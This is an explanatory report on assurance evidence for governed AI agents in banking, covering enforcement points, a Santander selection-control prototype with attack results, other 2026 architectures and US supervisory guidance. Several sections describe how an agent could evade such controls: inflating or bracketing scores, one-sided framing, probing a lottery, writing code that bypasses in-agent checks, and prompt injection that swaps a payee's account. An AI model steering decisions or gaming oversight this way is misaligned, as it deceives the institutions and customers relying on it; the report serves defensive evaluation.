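# From Working Prototype to Regulatory Assurance: The Evidence Needed for Governed Autonomous AI Agents

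## What is a governed agent, and what does assurance mean?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model decides, step by step, how to complete a task given in ordinary language. It acts through tools such as database queries, web requests, e-mail, program code and payment instructions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that the model determines the order and number of steps only while it works, so the same agent may take different routes through the same task on different runs. A reviewer therefore cannot read a single sequence of steps beforehand, as they could with a conventional payment program, where programmers write the sequence in advance.

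This matters far more when the agent moves money, discloses customer data or changes a record that is hard to restore than when it drafts a memo. Developers have begun to build controls around agents for such consequential actions. A governed agent is an AI system that plans and acts through tools, and whose consequential actions must pass controls it cannot change. Its governance architecture is the set of components outside the agent that limit, check, record or block what it does.

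Banks have started to try such systems with real money. On 2 March 2026, Santander (2026) and Mastercard (2026) jointly announced that an AI agent had carried out a payment from end to end. The payment ran through Santander's live payments infrastructure in a controlled environment, and the companies said they wanted to validate the operational and control framework under real conditions. The trade outlet The Paypers described it as a pilot, not a commercial rollout. One correct payment shows that the parts can work together, but a supervisor needs to know considerably more to decide whether thousands of customers may use such an agent.

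### One payment, from proposal to log

Suppose a company lets an agent pay listed suppliers up to €5,000 per invoice, but a member of the finance staff must approve any payment above €1,000. An invoice for €4,200 arrives.

The model reads the invoice, looks up the supplier and proposes a transfer. No money has moved yet, because the proposal is only a structured message. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) introduces AgentBound, a control framework in which such a message has five fields: the operation, the resource it touches, its parameters, a risk category and the context. Here the operation is a transfer, the resource is the company's bank account, and the parameters include the amount and the payee's account number.

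The message next reaches the enforcement point, the part of the software that allows a proposed action, blocks it or sends it to a person. The enforcement point checks identity (do the credentials belong to this agent?), permission (may this agent make transfers from this account?) and limits (is the amount below €5,000, and is the payee on the list?). Kaul and colleagues argue that it should also check whether an action the agent has the right to take should happen under present circumstances, which ordinary access systems do not check. For example, an agent authorized to issue refunds up to a certain sum may propose one that requires a manager's decision or falls within a seasonal blackout period. AgentBound therefore checks each action separately against three sets of rules: the authority delegated to the agent, the owner's signed rules, and a contract describing what the action does on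 the target system and whether anyone can reverse it. Each check results in permit, review or deny, and the strictest result applies.

Since €4,200 is above €1,000, the enforcement point holds the transfer and sends it to a member of the finance staff, who approves or refuses it. In AgentBound, an approval only satisfies the review requirement, so if the invoice had been for €6,000, the employee's approval could not have overridden the agent's limit.

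Once the employee approves the transfer, the bank carries it out. A log records the proposal, the verdict, the approver and the result. AgentBound's log entries are signed receipts that tie each action to the exact versions of the rules in force, so an outsider can later replay the decision and check whether the verdict is the same.

### Controls inside the model and outside it

Some of the restraints on this agent are within the model. Training and written instructions, such as "never pay an unlisted supplier", make certain behaviour more or less likely but do not prevent it. Kaptein and colleagues observe that an agent instructed not to e-mail customer data without approval will send such e-mails less often, but it may ignore or misread the instruction, or an attacker may manipulate it into overriding the instruction, and no mechanism then stops the e-mail. They are nearly as sceptical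 of checks that developers write into the agent's own code, because an agent that can write programs could in principle write one that bypasses those checks, and nobody can audit or update them independently of the agent.

The enforcement point, access permissions, external content filters and human approval are controls outside the model, and they work differently from controls inside it. For example, an agent without credentials for the payment system cannot pay anybody, whatever text it has read.

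External controls also have gaps. Kaptein and colleagues describe several in a conceptual paper that reports no experiments. Most access rules don't depend on what the agent did earlier. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send an e-mail, but doing the two in succession may amount to a leak. A person who faces too many approval requests, each with a lot of context to read, may approve them without proper review.

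Hidden text in the invoice could lead the model to replace the supplier's account number with a thief's. The agent's credentials would still be in order, the supplier's name would still be on the list, and the amount would still be within the limit. Only a rule that compares the account number with the company's own records, or an employee who looks closely, would stop the payment. Placing a control outside the model makes enforcement possible and gives an examiner something to inspect separately from the model, but it does not guarantee that the control checks the right thing or that every payment passes through it.

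### The four parts of assurance

Assurance is justified confidence in a stated claim, based on evidence that an independent party can examine. The first part of this definition follows the engineering usage in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international vocabulary standard that defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". The requirement that an independent party be able to examine the evidence comes from auditing.

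The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that a precisely defined property stays within stated limits, with limited uncertainty, for a stated time and under stated conditions. "The payment agent is safe" does not meet this definition. A much closer example is "During 2027, in the deployments listed here, no transfer above €1,000 leaves the account without the recorded approval of an authorised employee". The approval rule in this example is an invariant, a property that must be true in every state the system can reach.

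Evidence can consist of test results, inspections, simulations or audits. Auditors judge its quantity and its quality, and neither can replace the other. For example, ten thousand test payments in which nobody attempted fraud reveal very little about how an agent handles fraud, even though they reveal a lot about its ordinary operation.

An argument then connects the evidence to the claim. ISO/IEC/IEEE distinguish a valid argument, whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, from a sound one, whose premises are also true. Suppose an argument has two premises: the enforcement point blocks every unapproved transfer above €1,000, and every transfer passes through the enforcement point. It validly concludes that no such unapproved transfer leaves the account. But if an old batch-payment interface bypasses the enforcement point, the second premise is false and the argument does not support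 its conclusion, even if every test of the enforcement point succeeded. An assurance case is an argument of this kind written down in structured form, linked to its evidence, with its assumptions and doubts named.

The fourth part is the independent examiner, whom auditors require even though no outsider is mentioned in the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition of assurance. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets auditors' rules for assurance on matters other than historical financial information, such as sustainability reports or compliance with a law. Every engagement under it has at least three parties: the party responsible for the subject matter (here the company or bank that runs the agent), the practitioner who examines it, and the intended users of the report, such as a regulator or a risk committee. The practitioner cannot be the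 responsible party. The responsible party may commission the work and use the report, but it cannot be the report's only user. An examiner can therefore use a developer's own tests as evidence, but those tests do not amount to assurance, however good they are.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors offer assurance at two levels, and the names can mislead. The difference lies in what the standard calls engagement risk: the risk that the practitioner reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information under examination is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance the practitioner reduces this risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk. The definitions were still the same when the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) reissued the standard. Applied to the payment agent, the two levels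 might look like this:

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a wrong conclusion | Acceptable, but higher | Acceptably low |
| Typical work | Mostly questions to staff and analysis of figures; smaller samples; perhaps no tests of the controls | Tests of the controls, evidence from outside sources, larger samples |
| Form of the conclusion | Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the approval control failed in any material respect during 2027 | In our opinion, the approval control operated effectively in all material respects during 2027 |

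The IAASB requires limited assurance to raise users' confidence to a degree that is clearly more than inconsequential. The level of assurance can range from just above that minimum to just below reasonable assurance. Because this range is so wide, a limited assurance report ordinarily describes the practitioner's work in more detail than a reasonable assurance report does, and users need that description to judge how much assurance the conclusion provides.

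Reasonable assurance is less than absolute because practitioners test selectively, internal controls have inherent limitations, and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The IAASB treats both levels of assurance as matters of professional judgement that ordinarily cannot be quantified, so an engineer would be wrong to read "reasonable" as "95 per cent confidence".

The level of assurance needed depends on how much a wrong conclusion would harm the people who rely on it. The IAASB notes that in some cases the harm would be so great that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful. An agent that makes irreversible payments for many customers looks like such a case, although the IAASB did not write its standard with agents in mind and leaves the judgement to the practitioner.

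Some outside work gives no assurance in this sense. In an agreed-upon-procedures engagement, the practitioner performs procedures agreed with the client and reports the factual findings without drawing a conclusion. A security firm does something similar when it runs a list of attacks chosen by the bank and reports which ones succeeded. Its findings may be valuable evidence, but someone still has to decide whether they are sufficient to support the claim.

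### From a working test to a claim about deployments

Architectural feasibility is evidence that a governance architecture can be built and behaves as intended in its authors' own tests. Its typical sentence is "the block worked in our test". Assurance needs a sentence such as "the block works in every deployment covered by this claim", where a deployment is one installation of the agent, with its own model version, tools, data, users and rules. The first sentence reports something that happened. The second also covers payments that nobody has yet attempted, and it adds the following:

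- a definition of "works", including whether the block also fails when it stops a legitimate payment;
- a list of the deployments covered, and a rule for what happens to the claim when the bank replaces the model or adds a tool;
- a period, since a control that held in March may not hold in November;
- a tolerated failure rate, which may be zero, and a limit on the uncertainty around it;
- the attackers the block must withstand, with what they know and what they can do;
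- the conditions that must hold, including what the human approvers must notice and do;
- enough access to evidence for someone other than the builder to check all of this.

Conditions are easy to overlook because a test setting usually meets them by default. AgentBound's guarantees, for instance, hold only if signing keys stay secret, every action is evaluated before it goes to the outside system, and nobody can alter the log unnoticed. Kaul and colleagues also exclude prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that an agent reads, from the framework's scope. A bank that relied on AgentBound would have to include these assumptions and exclusions in its own claim, and the doctored invoice would fall under one of the exclusions.

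*Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, February 2026), a paper on a prototype from Santander's AI Lab, describes the way ahead as a move from "architectural feasibility" to "institutional-grade assurance". The second phrase is useful shorthand for assurance strong enough for a regulator, auditor or risk committee to rely on, but it is not a legal test and does not match either of the auditors' two levels.

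De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz also say their prototype still lacks formal guarantees, statistical stability across large-scale deployments, complete adversarial robustness and a validated account of its effect on people. Each gap requires a different kind of evidence.

Formal verification proves mathematically that an invariant, such as "no large transfer without approval", holds in every state that a precise model of the system can reach. Adversarial modelling starts with a threat model, which sets out who might attack, what they know, what they can do and what is assumed to be safe. It then measures the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their stated goal, preferably against an adaptive adversary who studies the defence and changes method after each failure. Evidence of statistical stability shows that measured failure rates stay within stated limits across repeated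 runs, deployments and time. Human-centred validation tests whether the human parts of a control work as intended with representative people, for instance whether finance staff who have already approved forty invoices that day notice that the account number on the next one has changed.

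## What does a working prototype show, and what does it leave unproved?

The enforcement point in the invoice example checks one proposed payment, while the prototype from Santander's AI Lab controls which options a person sees before making a decision. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz built it because an agent can steer a decision without breaking a rule. If a bank employee asks an agent to recommend fraud-detection software, the agent could leave out a suitable product or describe only the advantages of the one it ranks highest. Even if every product on its list complied with the bank's rules and the log was complete, the agent would still have largely determined the outcome.

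The paper uses "selection power" to mean influence over which candidates exist, which of them reach the person, and how the agent presents them. It uses "cosmetic alignment" for a system that passes every check on its actions and records while its outcomes depart systematically from what the institution intended. The proposed architecture lets the agent reason freely but removes most of its control over selection.

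### How the prototype works

A component outside the agent lists the candidates. It has no objective of its own and no memory of earlier runs, and it is designed to list more candidates than the task needs. In the experiments, it draws them from a small fixed pool of financial AI agents, each with mandatory disclosures and figures for risk, stability, latency and auditability. The list is then frozen so that the scoring agent cannot remove a candidate.

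The scoring agent rates each candidate on several scales (utility, risk and stability in the baseline) and writes reasons for and against it. It cannot change the list or the settings of the next component, the governed reducer, which turns the scored list into the set of options that the person sees. The reducer works through six steps:

1. It removes candidates that violate a hard rule, such as a regulatory requirement.
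2. It measures how widely the scores are spread. If the spread exceeds a limit (σ = 0.18 in the baseline), it rescales the scores or gives every candidate equal weight.
3. It removes any candidate that another candidate matches or beats on every scale and beats on at least one. The candidates that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier.
4. It sorts candidates into categories and caps the number from each category.
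5. It removes candidates that score below 0.3 on any scale.
6. It draws the final set in a weighted lottery.

For example, suppose that higher is better on all three scales. Product A scores 0.8 for utility, 0.6 for risk and 0.5 for stability, and product B scores 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The reducer removes B because A beats it on every scale. Product C, with 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7, stays because A beats it only on utility. The agent therefore cannot keep a candidate that another beats on every scale, but it still supplies the scores. If it gives C 0.5 for risk and 0.4 for stability, the reducer removes C, so the agent can indirectly exclude a candidate that it cannot remove from the list itself.

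The lottery needs random numbers that the agent cannot predict. An outside service generates them before scoring begins and records a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the numbers without disclosing them. It reveals the numbers only when the reducer makes its selection, and anyone can then check them against the commitment. In the paper's notation, this order is commit(E) ≺ score(A) ≺ reveal(E), where E is the random input and ≺ means "comes before". Because the agent scores the candidates without knowing E, it cannot adjust its scores to a particular draw.

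A presentation gate then checks what the person will read. Each option must have at least one argument for it, one against it, and disclosures such as risk and uncertainty. The gate also checks statements against source data and randomises the order of the options. If a required item is missing, the gate blocks the output.

Every component reports its condition as nominal, degraded or critical. Repeated or severe anomalies trip a circuit breaker, which slows or stops the output until a person reviews it. The baseline uses a threshold of two and a window of seven, which presumably means two anomalies within seven runs.

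### Fifteen tasks, twelve variants and five attacks

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz tested the prototype on five tasks in each of three settings: fraud detection, monitoring of payments infrastructure, and quarterly business reviews. The experiments ended with the options a person would have seen, and no real decision-maker took part. The attacks targeted selection, not the execution of payments or other actions.

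The baseline has every control switched on. Engineers use ablation, switching off parts one at a time, to test what each contributes. Seven of the twelve variants each remove or weaken one safeguard: the limit on the spread of scores, the diversity categories, a quota for exploring less favoured candidates, the secrecy of the random numbers, the gate's validation, the circuit breaker, or the secrecy of the reducer's thresholds. Of the other five, one starts with an empty candidate pool, one sets a minimum risk score of 0.95, one requires an extra disclosure, one makes the circuit breaker more sensitive, and one applies several kinds of stress at once.

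The authors then ran five scripted attacks. An attack counts as successful if it biases the presentation without triggering a block.

| Attack | What the script does | All settings | Fraud detection | Payments monitoring | Business reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance inflation | Amplifies the scores of a chosen candidate | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Threshold bracketing | Sets all scores just above the minimum | 0.748 | 1.000 | 0.640 | 0.605 |
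| Framing | Adds more favourable than unfavourable arguments for a chosen candidate | 0.300 | 0.340 | 0.560 | 0.000 |
| Ordering | Tries to influence the order of the options | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Entropy probing | Alternates the scale of the scores between runs to test the lottery | 0.344 | 0.393 | 0.590 | 0.050 |

With every control switched on, 45.3% of attacks still biased the presentation without being blocked. Success rates for single attacks also varied widely between settings. Framing succeeded 30.0% of the time on average, but it never succeeded in the business reviews and succeeded in more than half of the attempts in payments monitoring. A bank that relied on the average would have a poor estimate for either use.

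The paper names no language model for the scoring agent. The attacks are fixed changes to scores and reasons, although the paper's threat model assumes an agent that knows the architecture and adapts between runs.

### Why variance inflation probably succeeded every time

The reported success rate of 0.833 for variance inflation appears to understate the problem. The paper reports results for twelve configurations, the baseline and eleven variants. The variant with an empty pool has no results because it has no candidates to show. Two of the twelve, the variant that requires a risk score of at least 0.95 and the variant with extra disclosure, blocked every run. If variance inflation failed only in these two and always succeeded in the other ten, its average success rate would be 10/12, or 0.833, which is the rate reported in all three settings. The share of runs that ended in a block or in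 no action under this attack was 0.167, or 2/12.

This is an inference, since the appendix lists averages by configuration and by attack but not for each combination. Another set of averages supports it. The mean attack success rate was 0.478 across the ten configurations that did not block everything, and the mean across the five attacks should be the same if both cover the same runs. The two match if variance inflation has a success rate of 1.0, but the mean across attacks is only 0.445 if that rate is 0.833.

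The same calculation suggests that the rates in the table do not all cover the same configurations. Threshold bracketing shows no blocked runs, even though two configurations blocked everything, so its average must leave those two out, whereas the average for variance inflation includes them. Counted the same way, variance inflation succeeded in every run in which the system showed any options.

Variance inflation succeeded every time even in the baseline, where the limit designed to stop it, a cap on the spread of scores, was active. One possible explanation is that the limit rescales the scores and lets the run continue, so a biased presentation still counts as a success. The paper states that switching the limit off makes the system more sensitive to score amplification, and overall attack success did rise from 0.453 to 0.493. But if variance inflation already succeeded every time with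 the limit on, other attacks must account for the rise.

Threshold bracketing exploits the reducer differently. If every candidate scores 0.31 on every scale, all of them pass the 0.3 minimum, and the Pareto step removes none because no candidate beats another. The lottery then decides without any information about quality, which lets weak candidates through along with strong ones.

The ordering attack failed in every configuration because components outside the agent's control determine the order, whatever the agent writes about it. The prototype did best where the agent had no influence and worst where the reducer relied on numbers the agent supplied. This suggests taking scores from an independent source wherever possible, or at least comparing the agent's scores with one.

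### What the variants show about each control

Removing the diversity categories raised the attack success rate the most, from 0.453 to 0.573. This is consistent with the paper's claim that the categories help to protect the selection. Exposing the reducer's thresholds raised the rate to 0.493, and switching off either the gate's validation or the circuit breaker raised it to 0.480. Removing the exploration quota left it unchanged. Differences this small could be due to chance, because most combinations had few runs.

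"From Working Prototype to Regulatory Assurance" draws some conclusions that do not follow from these averages. Overall attack success was 0.453 whether or not the random numbers were secret, yet the paper says that revealing them to the scoring agent measurably increases its success at probing the lottery. Probing may have succeeded more often while other attacks succeeded less often, but the appendix does not report probing separately for this configuration. The share of runs in which the governance controls intervened rose from 0.011 to 0.044 when the gate's validation was switched off, although the paper says the controls intervene less often without it.

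The two configurations that blocked every run show that the system stops when no candidate meets a rule, which is much better than silently falling back to an unsuitable one. But this is an easy case, because a fixed rule rejects every candidate. A bank also needs to know whether the controls stop a bad option that resembles a good one, and the high success rates of the score attacks are discouraging on that point.

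De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz also claim in their abstract that the architecture "measurably bounds selection authority relative to conventional scalar pipelines", but they did not test a scalar pipeline, meaning a system that ranks candidates by a single score. Each of their variants keeps most of the controls, so the results can only show the effect of changing one part. To support the claim, they would have to give the same tasks and attacks to a system that presents the agent's highest-scoring candidates, which might do far worse than 0.453.

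### The selection risk index

The authors' main measure of the agent's remaining power is the selection risk index. For each candidate y, it compares how often y appears among the options shown with a benchmark of one divided by the number of options. With n options shown, the index is:

SRI = max over y of [P(y is shown) − 1/n]

In the paper's interpretation, zero means that no candidate has an advantage, and higher values mean that selection is more concentrated. The baseline scored 0.814.

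A probability cannot exceed 1, so the index cannot exceed 1 − 1/n for n options. Its maximum is 0.667 for three options, 0.800 for five, 0.833 for six and 0.857 for seven. An average of 0.814 is therefore possible only if at least some runs showed six or more options. The paper does not state how many options the system showed.

The baseline lottery settings, m = 2 and k = 1, do not resolve this, because neither of two possible readings fits the results. k is the exploration quota, but the paper does not explain m. The most natural reading is two ordinary options and one exploratory option, which caps the index at 0.667. The settings could also mean three options from each of the two diversity categories, which makes six and allows 0.814. But the variant with a single category would then show three options and could not exceed 0.667, and it scored 0.787. Dropping the exploration quota would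 leave four options and a maximum of 0.750, but that variant scored 0.819.

The formula has a more basic problem, because 1/n is the wrong benchmark for a fair lottery. If a lottery fairly picks three of four candidates, each candidate appears 75 per cent of the time, and the index is 0.75 − 0.333 = 0.417 even though none has an advantage. If the system always shows the same single option, the index is 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible score, even though the agent has complete control. A better benchmark would be n divided by the number of eligible candidates, which is each candidate's probability of appearing in a fair draw.

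These problems affect the study's central conclusion. The authors concede that selection remains concentrated but say the architecture prevents "deterministic capture", in which an agent can guarantee that its preferred candidate appears. Under variance inflation, the index averaged 0.714 in every setting. If the two configurations that blocked everything contributed zeros, the other ten averaged 0.714 × 12/10 = 0.857. That is the maximum for seven options, which the index reaches only when some candidate appears every time.

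That candidate may have appeared because the attack captured the selection, or because the pool was so small that the same candidates always appeared. The index cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it neither proves that capture occurred nor supports the claim that the architecture prevented it. The experiments produced structured logs of every run, so publishing the pool's size, the number of options shown and how often each candidate appeared would probably settle the question.

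### Visible failures and governance debt

The prototype scored 1.0 in every configuration for quality degradation visibility, which is the probability that the system reports a degraded or critical condition, given that quality has dropped. The authors acknowledge that this measure assumes the system detects quality drops correctly.

A perfect score is easy to achieve if only detected drops in quality count. Suppose quality drops in 100 runs, and the system detects ten of these drops and reports all ten. Its score is 10/10, or 1.0, although it missed the other 90. Measured against all 100 drops, the score would be 0.1. To calculate that score, an independent reviewer would have to decide which runs were bad without seeing the system's flags.

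In the baseline, 45 per cent of attacks biased the presentation without being blocked. Some of these runs may have carried a "degraded" flag, but the paper does not report how many. For any runs without the flag, the visibility score did not count the biased presentation as a drop in quality. The score therefore supports only the narrower claim that the system reports problems once it detects them.

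Governance debt is the share of runs that end in a block or in no action. The baseline figure was 0.011, or about one run in ninety, which the authors take as a sign that the controls cause little friction. A low figure is good when the agent behaves properly, but most of the runs behind this average appear to have been under attack, and controls that rarely intervene during attacks may be missing them. The two most successful attacks were threshold bracketing, which caused no interventions, and variance inflation, which seems to have caused none outside the two configurations that blocked everything.

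The remaining measure, framing entropy, is higher when the features in the agent's reasons are more varied, and zero when all the reasons share the same features. It was 1.617 in the baseline, 1.929 without the diversity categories and 2.223 under threshold bracketing. More attacks succeeded in the last two cases than in the baseline, so a high value is not evidence of balanced framing.

### The authors' account of what is missing

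De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz acknowledge most of the limits of their work. Besides the four gaps in proof, stability, robustness and human effects, they mention that the candidate pool was small and that the selection risk index depends on the number of options shown. They did not measure how much the extra steps slow the system. Their settings stayed fixed, so the results do not show what happens as an institution adjusts its thresholds over time. They also set no acceptable level of selection concentration, so a risk committee could not say whether 0.814 was acceptable even if the measure were sound.

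The researchers say they tested the architecture's invariants by experiment and not with a machine-checked proof. Their February paper refers to seven invariants by number but does not list them, so an outsider cannot tell from it which properties a proof would have to cover.

The paper describes these limitations as "a research agenda rather than a weakness". That is reasonable for a research prototype. The prototype was meant to show that controls over selection could be built and tested, and it did. The software runs, separates scoring from selection, keeps records and stops when no candidate satisfies its rules. The paper also includes attack results that are unfavourable to the design. But calling the limitations a research agenda does not help a bank decide whether to rely on the system today. Some of the gaps also don't require new research. The number of options shown and the name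 of the model only need to be reported, and a comparison with an ungoverned system needs only ordinary testing.

### Other architectures have similar gaps

Several other groups published governance architectures in 2026 and acknowledged some of the same limitations as Santander. In the framework by Kaptein and colleagues, each rule j assigns a proposed step a probability πⱼ that the step violates that rule. The framework combines these probabilities as v = 1 − ∏(1 − πⱼ). Ten rules that each return 0.1 yield 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, so many low probabilities can together block a step.

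This calculation makes sense only if 0.1 means a violation in one case out of ten. In the existing software, the numbers indicate only severity, because nobody has yet compared them with actual violation rates. Kaptein and colleagues call this calibration the central open problem. They also warn that an agent that can run code may start processes the control software does not observe.

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) presents RiskGate, a control system that allows an action only if the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly exceeds an estimate of hidden risk by a safety margin. The hidden risk has three parts: drift in the agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of groups, and patterns that appear only across several actions. In one worked example, an attacker attempts five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each just below the $5,000 limit that would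 require a second approval. After four transfers, the drift measure is only 0.00184 bits, well below the alarm threshold of 0.085. A rule that examines the whole sequence blocks the fifth transfer.

The example is a good argument for checking sequences, but Marín and Chaudhary calculated it from their equations with assumed values. They report no measured detection rates, false alarms or delays. A second calculated example shows a weakness in their warning system. Two healthy components raised the average, so the overall forecast put the danger point 1,219 operations away, although the fairness component alone would reach its warning zone after about 157. They also compared RiskGate with eleven documented agent failures and rated its coverage as high for two, partial for eight and low for one.

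*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software that separates an agent's proposals from the permission to carry them out. The paper illustrates the software with a customer-support agent, a data-analysis tool and a scheduled report, but does not measure how accurately it enforces permissions. In the support example, the software sends a reply automatically if its confidence value is at least 0.9, but the model itself supplies that value as part of its proposal. As with the scores in Santander's reducer, an external control depends on a number from the agent it is supposed to control. An overconfident model could therefore pass the check even if nobody attacked the system.

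*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) reports the most favourable figures. Its system attaches a certificate to each action, recording the decision, any approval and the evidence of what happened. "Proof" here means a record that a reviewer can replay, not a mathematical proof. The system chose the correct route (allow, simulate first, ask for approval or block) in all 96 test cases, while fixed rules did so in 58 per cent and a simple scoring method in 38 per cent.

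Wang generated the 96 cases by running 24 templates in four types of software environment. Every reported accuracy is a multiple of 1/24, which suggests that the environment seldom changed the result and the test had closer to 24 independent cases. Wang withholds the templates and exact thresholds, so outsiders cannot check whether the cases were difficult or whether the rules simply matched them. Wang also cautions that a perfect score on this benchmark does not mean the problem is solved. Only 52 per cent of the expected records from the software environments were present, because some environments provide weak or incomplete evidence.

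Wang's component tests are more informative than the perfect score. Without information about where data is going and whose account the agent is using, accuracy fell to 87.5 per cent. Removing the component that protects the records' integrity left routing accuracy unchanged but reduced the stability of their digital fingerprints from 1.0 to 0. A system can therefore make the right decisions in a test and still leave an auditor without reliable evidence of them.

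| Work | Evidence reported | Formal guarantees | Attacks and bypasses | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz | Prototype tested on fifteen tasks with scripted attacks | No machine-checked proof or worst-case limit | Adaptive and colluding agents remain untested | Few runs per combination; small candidate pool |
| Kaptein and colleagues | Formal framework and example rules; no experiments | Complete enforcement is an assumption about the environment | Agents might plan around thresholds or run code outside the controls | Risk scores lack calibration against real violations |
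| Marín and Chaudhary | Software, calculated examples and a comparison with known failures | No proof for simultaneous evaluations or partial failures | No guarantee against an attacker who understands the thresholds | No detection, false-alarm or delay figures |
| Jin and colleagues | Software and three illustrative cases | No formal safety guarantee | Tool descriptions may be incomplete or manipulated | No quantitative evaluation |
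| Wang | Software and 96 test cases from 24 templates | Stronger cryptographic verification remains future work | Some environments reveal an action only after it has happened | Test cases and thresholds are not public; later versions may perform differently |

All five works leave gaps in formal guarantees and measured performance. Tests with people receive much less attention. Jin and colleagues' system and Wang's system can both pause an action for human approval, but only de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz list the lack of tests of human behaviour as a limitation.

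## What do regulators ask for?

A bank supervisor can ask for evidence about an agent under a law, in published guidance, or through examiners' questions during an inspection. Only a law binds the bank directly. Guidance describes practices the supervisor considers sound, and examiners use it and their own judgement to decide what to inspect. In the United States, the main document on agents in banking is a guide for examiners. The European Union has a binding law, but it covers only some of the agents a bank might use.

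### The US guidance of April 2026 leaves agents out

SR 11-7, a guidance letter issued in 2011, described how US banks should check the statistical models behind decisions such as lending. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced it. The Federal Reserve published the new guidance as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The OCC, which supervises national banks, sent them the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, and withdrew older material, including a handbook booklet on the subject.

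The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A typical example is a formula that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The definition also excludes software that follows fixed rules not based on any such theory.

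The guidance does not cover the invoice agent from the earlier example, because the agent's language model is generative AI. It also excludes the enforcement point that compares €4,200 with a €5,000 limit, because that check follows a fixed rule. It would still cover a conventional fraud score that the agent consulted before paying.

The agencies leave each bank to determine suitable controls for anything outside the guidance through its own risk management. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, objects that bankers must sort out many concerns about agents themselves.

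SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers. The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, so an examiner could not fault a bank merely for lacking the kind of validation report it describes. They can still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

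The guidance still helps explain what US supervisors mean by checking a model. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies divide validation into three parts. Assessing conceptual soundness involves examining the model's design, assumptions and development tests. Outcomes analysis compares the model's results with real-world outcomes. Ongoing monitoring checks for deterioration as products, customers or market conditions change.

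A bank could voluntarily apply the same method to the invoice agent. It would first ask why the designers chose these limits, and whether the payee check compares account numbers as well as names. It would then compare the agent's payments with the sums the company owed, and repeat the comparison after adding suppliers or changing the language model.

The agencies also describe "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts with relevant knowledge, enough independence to remain objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed. These experts may work for the bank. The agencies hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk department. This view of independence is looser than the one in the auditors' standard ISAE 3000.

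In April, the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request collects comments from banks and the public and creates no duties.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC took up agents on its own later that year. Its Bulletin 2026-54 of 4 November, *Super Intelligence* (2026), announced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence". The OCC (2026) explains in the framework that the term comes from a recent executive order and refers to the technologies US law previously called artificial intelligence, along with their promise and rapidly advancing capabilities. An ordinary customer-service chatbot would therefore count. *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the OCC as the first federal bank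 regulator to release a supervisory framework specifically about AI.

The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse increase. The system's technical sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. For higher-consequence uses, the OCC suggests tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation.

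Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes an illustrative scale that applies this principle. It runs from Tier 4, for tools under human control that expose no customer or financial data, to Tier 1, for systems that have significant autonomy and may affect customers or finances. The invoice agent pays sums up to €1,000 without approval, so it would probably belong in one of the upper tiers. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, the tiers have no mandatory scoring formula or fixed set of controls. Two banks could therefore defensibly place the same agent in different tiers.

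The OCC groups sixteen components under six pillars:

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is unfit for the purpose | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What may prevent unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Human controls; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
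| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect, contain and recover from failures | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Whether there is evidence that controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

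Human controls and cybersecurity each belong to two pillars, so the table has eighteen entries for sixteen components.

The purpose pillar affects all later evidence because it determines what counts as a failure. The OCC suggests that banks could state an agent's boundaries in testable terms. A boundary such as "pays only listed suppliers and never more than €5,000 per invoice" can be tested, unlike "helps with accounts payable". Mayer Brown reports that the OCC also says an action outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable.

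If the invoice agent pays a genuine bill from a supplier that is not on the list, nobody loses anything, but the control has failed. A test that counted only financial losses would record this payment as a success and understate the control's failure rate.

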